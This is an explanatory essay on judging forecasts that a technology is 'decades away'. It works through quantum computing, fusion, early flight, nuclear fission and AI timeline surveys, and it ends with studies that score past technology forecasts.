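# When a technology said to be decades away arrives early: how scientists revise their judgement

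## What it means to say a technology is decades away

Scientists and engineers commonly forecast that a technology, such as fusion power or a large quantum computer, is "decades away", and governments, investors and other scientists plan around these forecasts. The forecasts are often right, but sometimes the technology arrives within a few years and the scientist has to decide what to make of the old judgement. It may have been wrong because the obstacles were smaller than they looked. It may have been sound but unlucky, as a forecast of a one-in-ten chance of rain can be sound even if it rains. Or listeners may have thought the scientist was forecasting something else. People regularly ask the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson a version of this question, and he replies that his date has only drawn nearer (Aaronson, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*).

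These cases are hard to tell apart if the forecast was vague. An arrival claim is a statement that a named capability will or will not exist by some date. It has five parts: the capability, the standard it has to meet, the date, the probability, and the conditions, such as steady funding or an idea nobody has had yet. Public forecasts often leave some of these out.

### Making a vague claim checkable

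The example here is quantum computing. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 during a calculation and give a plain 0 or 1 when measured. Heat, vibration and stray light disturb physical qubits, so errors pile up. Error correction groups many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. Each logical qubit takes from 10 to more than 1,000 physical ones, according to Brookings' *What to do while pursuing the promise of quantum computing*. A machine that can use error correction to run a long calculation reliably is called fault-tolerant. The calculation that worries governments is Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. RSA, a common form of internet encryption, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy while recovering them from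 the product is very hard. In RSA-2048 the product has up to 617 digits, according to Farkas (2026), *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*. Shor's method turns the problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one divides successive powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then they repeat, a cycle of four. Half of four is two, 2² is 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. A large fault-tolerant quantum computer could find the length of the cycle for a 617-digit number in a reasonable time, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do so.

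In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told analysts that 15 years would probably be on the early side for "very useful quantum computers" and 30 on the late side, but that if you picked 20, "a whole bunch of us would believe it". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang just tanked quantum-computing stocks*, reported that the remark cut the share prices of several quantum companies by more than a third in a day. Huang gave a range, but nobody could score his forecast without first deciding what counts as "very useful".

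| Part | Huang's words | One checkable version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | "very useful quantum computers" | A quantum computer factors an RSA-2048 number |
| Standard | None | In under a week, on a number whose factors the operators did not know |
| Date | 15, 20 or 30 years | By January 2040, 2045 or 2055 |
| Probability | "early side", "a whole bunch of us would believe it", "late side" | 10%, 50% and 90% |
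| Conditions | None | Funding holds at about its 2025 level, and whoever succeeds says so publicly |

The percentages and the choice of factoring are guesses at what Huang meant. A chemist might have chosen simulating molecules instead, and the date for that could differ by years.

Whether a technology has arrived depends on the standard used to judge it. Without a standard, factoring on a quantum computer arrived long ago. An IBM group factored 15 in 2001, and by late 2024 the record was a 35-bit number, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. A standard can also be too strict. The preprint *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that a machine with 26,000 physical qubits could break another widely used type of encryption in a few days, but that RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred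 times longer. Such a machine would miss the one-week limit in the table even though it could break RSA.

Huang also gave a reason for his date. He said the number of qubits was five or six orders of magnitude short, or too small by a factor of 100,000 to a million (PC Gamer has the full quotation). This fits an often-cited calculation in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019), which called for 20 million noisy qubits; Google's newest chip when Huang spoke had 105. Four months later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the requirement to under a million on the same assumptions about the hardware, though the run would take up to a week instead of eight hours. Anyone who knew Huang's reason would have known to re-examine the qubit shortfall.

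Craig Gidney, who works at Google, has made a prediction that is almost fully specified, lacking only the conditions it depends on. In a comment under Aaronson's post, he gave a better than 90% chance that before 2030 at least one group will reach an error rate of one in a trillion per operation for a basic class of operations on logical qubits. He chose this threshold so that any unexpected kind of failure would be obvious without statistical analysis.

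The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, some AI researchers were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, the date in the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Others were asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their combined answer was 2116, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 69-year gap is odd, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Slow uptake should not explain it, since the occupation question told people to "Think feasibility, not adoption". According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the earlier, task-based dates have had far more coverage.

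Forecasters most easily leave out the conditions their forecasts depend on, sometimes without realizing it. In 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, which he has scored every January since, including one that a robot able to help elderly people physically, with washing or getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he now admits that he had expected funders to pay for the basic research, and they did not. When a forecast depends on an idea nobody has had yet, the condition is harder to write down because nobody can describe the idea in advance. Gidney recalls that researchers widely assumed factoring an n-bit number needed at least n logical qubits, until Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to use fewer in 2024. A forecaster in 2023 could not have dated their discovery, but could have said that the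 forecast assumed nobody would find a way to use fewer than n.

Brooks writes most of his dates as "NET", for "no earlier than", so they can be wrong only if the technology arrives sooner. He counts the 2028 date for the care robot as correct, for example, while adding that the real date is "much, much further away". A good record on such dates is evidence that a forecaster seldom overrates the difficulty, but it is little help in predicting when a technology will arrive.

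### Demonstration, product and wide use

A technology arrives in stages. A demonstration publicly shows for the first time that the capability exists. A useful product is one a customer can buy and rely on for a job. Wide use comes when a large share of the people who could use the technology do. Some forecasters date these stages separately. Brooks, for example, puts the laboratory demonstration of a robot that can find its way around almost any American home no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

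The stages can be decades apart. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, remembers a talk in 1987 that showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. He first rode in a predecessor of the Waymo robot taxi in 2012. By 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the cars there. Anyone who said in 1987 that self-driving cars were decades away was right about the taxi service, though a demonstration had already taken place. Brooks estimates from cases like this one that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. He adds that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty years. The order of the stages is better supported than his numbers of years, since he chose the cases himself. When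 a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he dismissed the idea as the usual mistake of thinking one's own time is special.

Even for taxis, whether the technology has arrived depends on the standard used. Waymo's cars carry no driver, but according to Brooks, remote staff send them instructions when they are stuck, and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers left open. He does not regard this as what the companies were promising in 2018, though most passengers probably would. He has since relaxed the standard for his forecast about robot taxis in fifty American cities to include cars with remote help, and he says so openly.

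Fusion forecasters have long predicted progress in stages. In February 1968 the physicist David Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that the power grid might have to wait another 20 to 30 years (reprinted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*). Researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California first achieved ignition, in which the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver to it, on 5 December 2022 (Hruby 2022, *NNSA Administrator Hruby's remarks at the NIF press conference*). Kim Budil, who directs the laboratory that runs the facility, said afterwards that a power plant was "probably decades" away and that even this would depend on a concerted investment effort, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. Her caution is consistent with the celebration of ignition, since a demonstration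 can come decades before a product.

Huang's critics missed a distinction of this kind. Alan Baratz, the chief executive of the quantum company D-Wave, called him "dead wrong" and said that businesses such as Mastercard were using his company's technology "right now, today". Brookings describes that market as a small base of customers who pay to solve some optimisation problems, with D-Wave's revenue at $8.8 million. Both men could be right, because Baratz was talking about an early product for a narrow job, while Huang was estimating when there would be a machine that most people in the field would call very useful. For many of them, that means one that beats ordinary computers at chemistry or codebreaking. Neither man's date settles whether D-Wave's machines do their narrow job better than an ordinary computer would.

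### Prior, likelihood ratio and arrival rate

Once a claim has all its parts, evidence can count for or against it. Suppose a plumber is inspecting an old boiler and knows that about one in ten boilers of that age has a cracked heat exchanger. Her prior, the probability she gives to "this boiler is cracked" before examining it, is one in ten. She switches it on and hears knocking. Say six in ten cracked boilers knock, and two in ten uncracked ones do. Knocking is then three times as probable if the boiler is cracked as if it is not, and this three is called the likelihood ratio. The knocking should raise her estimate that the boiler is cracked, but a crack is still less likely than not, because most old boilers are uncracked and a fair number of those knock too. A noise that all old boilers make, cracked or not, would have a likelihood ratio of one and should not change her estimate, even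 if it sounds alarming.

An engineer opens a boiler's casing and sees no crack. Each year, about one in twenty of the sound boilers still working fails. This is the arrival rate, the chance per year that something happens given that it has not happened yet. She tells the owner to expect about another twenty years, which is the correct average. The boiler stops working in its second winter. On her figures, the chance of a failure that early was roughly one in ten, so she may just have been unlucky. She may also have missed a crack, which the early failure makes more probable than before. Or perhaps only the thermostat has failed, which her estimate did not cover.

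If a scientist says a technology is "about twenty years" away because it has a steady one-in-twenty chance of arriving each year, the forecast also implies a chance of nearly one in four that it will arrive within five years, even if nobody mentions it. Real arrival rates seldom stay steady. They jump when someone finds a missing idea or when funding increases sharply, so the forecast should state the conditions it depends on.

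### Rolling dates and fixed dates

If a boiler has a one in twenty chance of failing each year, a plumber should say it will last about twenty years. If it survives ten more winters and the yearly risk is unchanged, the plumber should say "about twenty years" again. A forecast that stays the same number of years away as time passes is a rolling date. It is the right forecast when a technology's arrival depends entirely on an event that nobody can foresee, though people usually treat it as a joke against the forecaster, sometimes deservedly. A fixed date suits work whose remaining steps are known, and it gets closer as time passes, so a technology twenty years away in 2015 is ten years away in 2025. A rolling date becomes less credible over time, because each decade without an arrival is some evidence that the arrival rate was lower than the forecaster believed.

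The estimated wait for fusion power has at times grown as the years passed. A physicist with 60 years in the field recalled in Physics Today that the reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away after 20 years, and 30 years away after 30. He thought a commercial reactor might now be more than 50 years away. He also remembered people telling the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

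Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always decades away against 45 published remarks from 1985 to 2022. They separated the first fusion power on the grid from the first commercial plant. At the most pessimistic points, first power was expected in 29 years and a commercial plant in 53. They report that the expected wait for first power was 19.3 years three decades ago, 28.3 two decades ago, 27.8 one decade ago and 17.8 at the time of writing. Counting from 2022, the last year of their data, those waits point to about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected year slipped by 19 years in the first decade. In the second it slipped by nearly ten, about as fast as time passed, and in the third it stayed the same.

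That is encouraging for fusion, but the evidence is weak. The four figures match a curve that Takeda and his colleagues fitted to remarks by different people, and a straight line fitted to the same remarks shows no statistically significant trend. Some of the remarks are the joke itself, and the team counted "A working fusion reactor is always just 30 years away" as a forecast of 30 years. Takeda is also chief strategist of a fusion start-up, as Gizmodo notes. A better test is to ask a forecaster for a calendar year and compare it with the year the same person gave in an interview a decade earlier.

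## What the famous wrong dates for flight and fission rested on

People who distrust the phrase "decades away" usually bring up powered flight and nuclear energy. Wilbur Wright reportedly said in 1901 that flight was fifty years off, and he and his brother Orville flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and a team under Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942. How relevant these cases are to a forecast made today depends on what each man said and why he said it.

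### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The evidence for the remark is Wilbur's own later account. Accepting a gold medal in Paris on 5 November 1908, he said he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years", according to *Great Aviation Quotes*. Another quotation collection, Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, has slightly different wording. Wilbur was speaking seven years after the event, to people who had come to honour him and would enjoy a joke at his own expense. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a short history of the 1901 season, quotes him as writing that he had predicted men would fly, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered him saying "Not within a thousand years". Wilbur was 34 that summer, so fifty years was roughly the rest of a lifetime, and the thousand years is probably an exaggeration. None of these accounts cites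 a document from 1901 for its figure.

There is better evidence that Wilbur was gloomy. The brothers were testing a glider on the North Carolina coast, where a storm with 93 mph winds was followed by swarms of mosquitoes. Another history with the same title, *Not Within a Thousand Years*, reports that Orville wrote to their sister that the mosquitoes' arrival was the start of "the most miserable existence I have ever passed through". The glider also lifted far less than they had calculated. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders, told them that their results were better than anyone's before. But Wilbur considered the experiments a failure, given the time and money they had spent.

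They had calculated the lift from a standard formula:

lift = k × (speed)² × (wing area) × C

Here k is a constant for the pressure of air, and C depends on the wing's shape and tilt. The accepted value of k was 0.005, in units of pounds, miles per hour and square feet, and the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had published a C of about 0.545 for a tilt of three degrees. For the 1901 glider, with 308 square feet of wing in a 17 mph wind, the formula gives a lift of about 240 pounds, roughly the weight of the machine and its pilot. That autumn the brothers worked out from their own measurements that k was nearer 0.0033, which reduces the calculated lift to about 160 pounds. Much of Wilbur's discouragement therefore came from an error in a reference table, which he could correct within months.

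The best evidence of what he thought in 1901 is a talk he gave to engineers in Chicago on 18 September, at Chanute's invitation, a few weeks after leaving the camp. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, preparing it made him go back over everything the brothers had done. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wright (1901) divided the problem into wings, engines, and balance and steering. He considered wings and engines largely solved, and said that once someone had worked out balance and steering, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He gave no date, but a listener could have learned more from this than from the fifty-year estimate, because he identified the missing part and the brothers were already working on it. They had found that twisting the wings kept a glider level better than shifting the pilot's weight.

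The Wright brothers' pessimism lasted about a year. According to a 1908 account of their work, which *Wilbur Wright (in France)* (2017) summarises in English, they had little hope of a quick solution until 1902, when their third glider flew so well that they thought a practical powered machine was possible.

### Newcomb's argument from scale

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his time, gave a more considered reason for doubt in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in the month of Wright's talk. He asked readers to imagine two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger one weighs eight times as much, because weight grows with the cube of length. Its wings have only four times the area, because area grows with the square, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the weight. Newcomb concluded that the first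 successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying even one man would require "some new metal or some new force".

The scaling law is correct, but it does not by itself rule out a large machine. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Moving eight times the weight at that speed takes about eleven times the power, assuming air resistance stays in the same proportion to weight. Newcomb reckoned that the larger engine would give less than eight times the power, so if nothing else changes, a big enough copy cannot fly.

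But engines and wings were both changing. When Chanute introduced Wright in Chicago, he said the lightest steam engines had dropped from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. Newcomb had pictured a wing as a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, which would have to be as stiff as a board. Chanute's double-deck glider got its stiffness from a frame braced like a bridge. In 1908 the French aviator Henri Farman flew an aeroplane with 535 square feet of supporting surface, about an eighth the area of Newcomb's sheet.

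Newcomb wrongly assumed that a larger machine must have the same design as a smaller one. He knew that he was assuming this. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could escape the law by, in effect, joining many small machines together. In the longer version of his essay, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb replies that this is "quite true" and limits his law to machines "on the same model throughout". He then asks how anyone would combine the forces of so many small machines. By the end, he claims to have demonstrated, as completely as physics allows, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances by air. His law could not support that conclusion because it applied only to machines of the same design.

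Newcomb also asked how a pilot could ever land, since an aeroplane that slows down begins to fall. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) dates that passage to *The Independent* of 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the first powered flight. Newcomb doubted that any inventor had solved the problem even on paper. Yet Wilbur Wright had told the Chicago engineers two years earlier that he and Orville landed their 1900 glider at more than 20 mph without damaging the machine or injuring the pilot.

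The claim of a complete demonstration is harder to date, and it does not appear in the 1901 article. According to the preface to *Side-lights on Astronomy*, the essay came mainly from *The Independent* and partly from *McClure's Magazine*, which had published the 1901 article, so Newcomb probably wrote the sentence in 1903, or at the latest for the 1906 book. The sentence is only about a practicable machine and long distances, whereas in the popular version he declared flight impossible. Even the narrower claim had failed by 1911, when Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's sentence against him.

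The Wrights overstated the case in the other direction. In a December 1905 letter, they called it "quite wrong" to say that flight had been waiting for light engines, and claimed that engines designed fifty years earlier would have worked. By their own figure, a good aeroplane could carry about 66 pounds per horsepower. Chanute put the lightest steam engine of the mid-1880s at 60 pounds per horsepower, which would have left six pounds per horsepower for everything else, including the pilot.

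### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's neutrons

Rutherford made his remark at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, and *The Times* reported it the next day. A newspaper summary is less reliable than a transcript but far more reliable than a recollection seven years later. Rutherford had been discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atomic nuclei. A proton that hit could release much more energy than it carried, but nearly all of them missed, so the experiments used more energy overall than they released. He called this a poor and inefficient way to produce energy and said that anyone who expected power from it was talking moonshine, which was correct for proton beams.

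Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, later recalled that reading the report annoyed him and set him thinking about neutrons. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it as it repels a proton. Szilard realised that if some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. If each reaction causes k others on average, one reaction leads to kⁿ reactions after n steps. If k is below one, the process dies out. If k is two, eighty steps give about 10²⁴ reactions, and the energy used to produce the first neutron becomes negligible. Rutherford's calculation assumed that the experimenter had to start every reaction separately.

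Szilard, Rutherford's critic, applied for a patent in 1934, but he did not know which element would work, and by late 1938 he had nearly given up. That December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, the process now called fission. Rutherford could fairly have said that no known reaction would yield power and that he could not tell whether anyone would find one, but he claimed more than he knew when he called the idea "moonshine."

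### Fermi's ten percent

Early in 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep work on uranium secret in case it led to a bomb. Isidor Rabi, Fermi's colleague at Columbia University, asked Fermi for his opinion. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave out neutrons when it split, and that a chain reaction might then follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten percent chance of dying. The story comes from Szilard's recollections, published in 1968 after his death, so the wording is uncertain.

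If the story is accurate, Fermi had given a good reason to act. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm times the loss it would prevent exceeds its cost, so at ten percent the loss only has to be more than ten times the cost. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent radium for an experiment, and the loss he feared was Nazi Germany getting an atomic bomb first. In March he and Walter Zinn found that uranium gave out about two neutrons per fission, and Fermi's group got a similar result.

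By Szilard's account, he and Fermi disagreed mainly about what caution required. Fermi thought a cautious scientist should play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought he should assume it was real and prepare. They could have disagreed about this even if both had put the chance at ten percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, retold the episode in a widely read 2017 essay. In his version, Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. That still leaves a 10% chance that it was possible, but a reader would take it as a denial. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi said a year later that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years off. He admitted that he had not kept the citation, so that date should not be used as evidence until someone finds the source.

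### Dates that depended on a budget

In 1976 the US agency then in charge of fusion research published a plan with five levels of funding. At the highest level, a demonstration power reactor would run in 1990. The next three levels put it in 1993, 1998 and 2005, and the lowest, which kept spending roughly flat, gave no date. People who say the planners promised fusion by 1990 leave out that the date depended on the highest level of funding. By the 1990s Congress was spending less than the lowest level, after inflation.

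The planners may still have been wrong about what the money would have bought. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, has received billions of dollars and is more than a decade late, so a lack of money was probably not the only obstacle.

The cases differ in what could have told a listener that the forecast was out of date.

| Claim | Ground | What to watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
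| Wilbur Wright, 1901: fifty years | A discouraging season | The next glider |
| Newcomb, 1901: a new metal or force needed | A physical limit that applied to one design | Lighter engines, stiffer frames |
| Rutherford, 1933: moonshine | A missing method | A reaction that sets off others |
| Fermi, 1939: ten percent | A missing measurement | The number of neutrons per fission |
| Fusion plan, 1976: 1990 to 2005, or never | Funding | The yearly budget |

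A physical limit is the only one of these grounds that can justify "never", and only for the designs it covers. The lack of a known method does not support a particular date, such as "fifty years", because nobody knows how long it will take to find one.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that this happens all the time. He writes that a scientist who says "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do the thing", which feels the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two. He cites Wilbur Wright and Fermi, who could not foresee their own success two or three years ahead. Outsiders are worse placed, because a technology arrives when the best-informed group is ready, and everyone else knows less than that group. Forecasters also judge difficulty by their current tools, as he thinks Rutherford did in 1933, when splitting atoms was slow and laborious.

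Yudkowsky was writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He expected no event to work like a fire alarm, which lets everyone know at once that they can leave the building without looking foolish. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75% reacted, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thought the signs of advanced AI would always be open to argument, like the smoke, and that people who waited for clear signs would prepare too late.

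He claims that a listener learns almost nothing from hearing experts call a technology "decades away". They would be about as likely to say this when the technology is near as when it is far off, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. He does not claim that the phrase means "soon", and he says that people also called flight decades away when it really was decades away.

The flight and fission cases support this only in part. Wilbur Wright's pessimism in August 1901 was a poor guide to when flight would come, but by September he could name the one large problem left, and after the 1902 glider he expected to succeed. An experiment that took weeks could test Fermi's ten percent estimate. The people doing the work had useful signals a year or more ahead, though an outsider would have had to ask them for more than a date to learn of them. A forecast that always stays the same number of years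 away is also not a mistake if success depends on a chance discovery that is equally likely each year.

### Lists that keep only the misses

Yudkowsky's examples are famous because the forecasts were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Suppose ten technologies that experts had called decades away arrived within five years. A list of those ten would look the same whether the experts had made 200 such forecasts and been right 95% of the time, or made only twenty and been wrong half the time. To find the error rate, someone has to collect forecasts before the outcomes are known and score them all.

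Such collections can be unreliable even as lists of wrong predictions. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes Wilbur's fifty-year estimate and an early prediction that flying one or two passengers across the Atlantic would be prohibitively expensive. The prediction about cost was a good forecast for about three decades. When Pan American began regular transatlantic passenger flights by aeroplane in 1939, a one-way ticket cost $375, more than many Americans earned in three months.

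Fusion has a clearer example. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that researchers would find a way to control fusion energy within twenty years. Three years later Edward Teller, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, told a conference in Geneva that fusion power might not be economic before the end of the century, partly because radiation would make the reactor hard to maintain. Teller was right, and his forecast seldom appears in lists of famous predictions.

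The selection objection weakens any claim about how often experts are wrong, but a single case can still show that a mistake is possible. Wilbur Wright knew as much about gliding as almost anyone alive, and he was wrong about his own work by more than forty years. The misses are also little evidence of how often experts say "decades" when a technology is far away. Yudkowsky's likelihood ratio of one depends on comparing that with how often they say it when the technology is close, and he gives no count of the forecasts that came true.

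## Setting a starting probability from forecasts that have come due

Several groups have collected old technology forecasts and scored both the dull and the famous ones. The forecasts' error rates can provide a starting probability for a new claim. These rates are rough, partly because the scorers disagreed about what counted as correct.

### Four sets of long-range forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright had a panel of eight technologists rate the list after that date for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Fye and colleagues scored a mix of short- and long-term forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Mullins, a member of that team, later scored only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects such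 as population and energy as well as technology, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Kott and Perconti, two managers at the US Army's research laboratory, examined forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and sensors of 2020 in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018).

| Scorer | Forecasts | Right if | Share right | Direction of error |
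| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albright | 100, by two futurists | The innovation existed by 2000, on the panel's average rating | About 45% | The test could only catch innovations that came late or never |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, from many sources | The event came within 30% of the forecast's length, on either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Early and late about equally often |
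| Mullins | 435, from 16 reports | The same 30% rule | 35% | Balanced overall, but expert forecasts that came true did so about six years early |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from five military sources | The technology was ready for use by 2020 | 76%, with part marks | The test could only catch technologies that came late or never |

Much of the gap between the 14% and the 76% probably comes from the scoring. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 is right if the technology arrived between 1997 and 2003. If it arrived in 1994, the forecast is wrong under that rule, but Kott and Perconti would have counted it as right because they asked only whether the technology existed by the forecast date. They also set a low bar for existence, counting a technology if any advanced country had tested a finished system, put it on sale or tried it out in service.

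Kott and Perconti's other choices probably raised the forecasters' scores too. The ten assessors were senior civilian scientists in the US Army, judging predictions about their own field. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements too vague to assess, and vague forecasts tend to come from people who are unsure. But where a writer had said that a technology might be possible if research went well, they shortened this to a flat statement that it would be available, which made the forecast harder to get right. One of the five sources was a thriller, *The War in 2020*, by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer.

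The futurists' 45% is more worrying than it looks because they were so confident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that they really did expect about that many to come true, and didn't just mean that most of the items had a good chance. His reason was that the book has a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds as high as five to one, or about 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list likelier than that. They were right about the business use of computers and television direct from satellites, but wrong about human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

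The studies agree most about which fields are predictable. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication came true, against fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for technologies that collect or process information and 65% for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, though they could not explain why. Albright suggests that computing costs were already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extrapolate the trend. This seems right, so the first thing to check about a new technology is whether any aspect of it has a measured trend.

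Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 and that nobody had forecast. Albright's panel could not count them either, because it started from a list of forecasts. No study gives this number, though it is the one that someone worried about an early arrival would most want.

### The experts of 1964

Mullins sorted her forecasts by method. Sixty-one came from asking experts, nearly all of them in a survey that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran in 1964 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Ten of the 61, or 16%, came true on time, the lowest rate of any method with more than a handful of forecasts. Of the forecasts made by extending a measured trend, 48% came true on time.

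Of the other 51 forecasts, 12 came true outside the window. The remaining 39, nearly two-thirds of all the forecasts, had still not come true when Mullins checked in 2018, although the RAND experts had given no date later than 2000. Most of the errors were therefore in expecting a technology too soon, unlike in the stories about Rutherford and the Wright brothers, where it arrived earlier than expected.

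The experts' predictions that came true tended to do so early. Excluding three extreme cases, they came true six years early on average, and none was more than ten years late. One of the extreme cases was expected to take 36 years but took seven, coming true in 1971. However, some predictions only appear to have come true early. For example, the RAND experts predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in service since 1942. It is hard to believe that the experts did not know about the bazooka, so they probably had something better in mind that the scorers could not identify.

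Mullins's data do not show that experts forecast better than an uninformed guess, although she concludes that every method does. She defined a guess as a date picked at random from a 59-year span. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven years, so a guess would fall within it 12% of the time, and longer forecasts have wider windows. Averaged over all lengths, guessing succeeds 21% of the time. With the extreme cases removed, the experts succeeded 17% of the time. Her test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and she took the lack of proof that experts were worse as evidence that they were better. The sample is too small to show either. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work for the foundation Open Philanthropy, also does not find the comparison with guessing convincing.

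Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. In Mullins' longer forecasts, experts were poor at both. About a third of their predictions had come true at all, whatever the date, against about two-thirds of those based on measured trends. The comparison is not quite fair, because the RAND experts were asked about things like advanced robots, while many of the trend forecasts were about the size of cities. Even so, it gives no reason to trust experts' judgement of whether something will happen over thirty years.

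These numbers are hard to apply to a scientist who says "decades away" for a more basic reason. Mullins' rules treat a phrase like "thirty years away" as a prediction that the thing will not happen sooner, but all 435 predictions in her collection are that something will happen.

There is little evidence on the accuracy of predictions that something will not happen. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters said that nine developments would occur within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen of the eighteen predictions were right, but their summary does not separate the two kinds. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions that things would stay as they were did no better than predictions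 of change. This counts against people who say "not yet", but Wise was looking back from 1976, so a prediction made in 1890 that nothing would change had had 86 years to be proved wrong. He also found that expertise in the subject made no difference to accuracy.

In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and their wording was often too loose to score. For example, one RAND forecast predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not specify how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. His criticism is fair, and the 16% is not a general law. But anyone who has to assign a probability to a claim today will use some error rate, and the rates from these studies are a better basis than a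 memory of a few famous mistakes.

### Costs that fell faster than experts expected

Energy researchers have better data because they regularly ask experts for a range of future costs and can later check them against actual prices. These forecasts are about the cost of existing technologies, so they don't directly test how well experts predict when a new one will first appear, but they do show how well experts judge the speed of progress.

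In 2015 a team in the United States surveyed specialists on the future cost of wind power. Five years later costs had fallen far more than the specialists expected, and the team repeated the survey. In the new survey, which Wiser and colleagues (2021) reported in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, the experts roughly halved their forecast of costs in 2050. They may have responded correctly to a surprise, or they may have extended the latest run of good years, and we won't be sure which until 2050.

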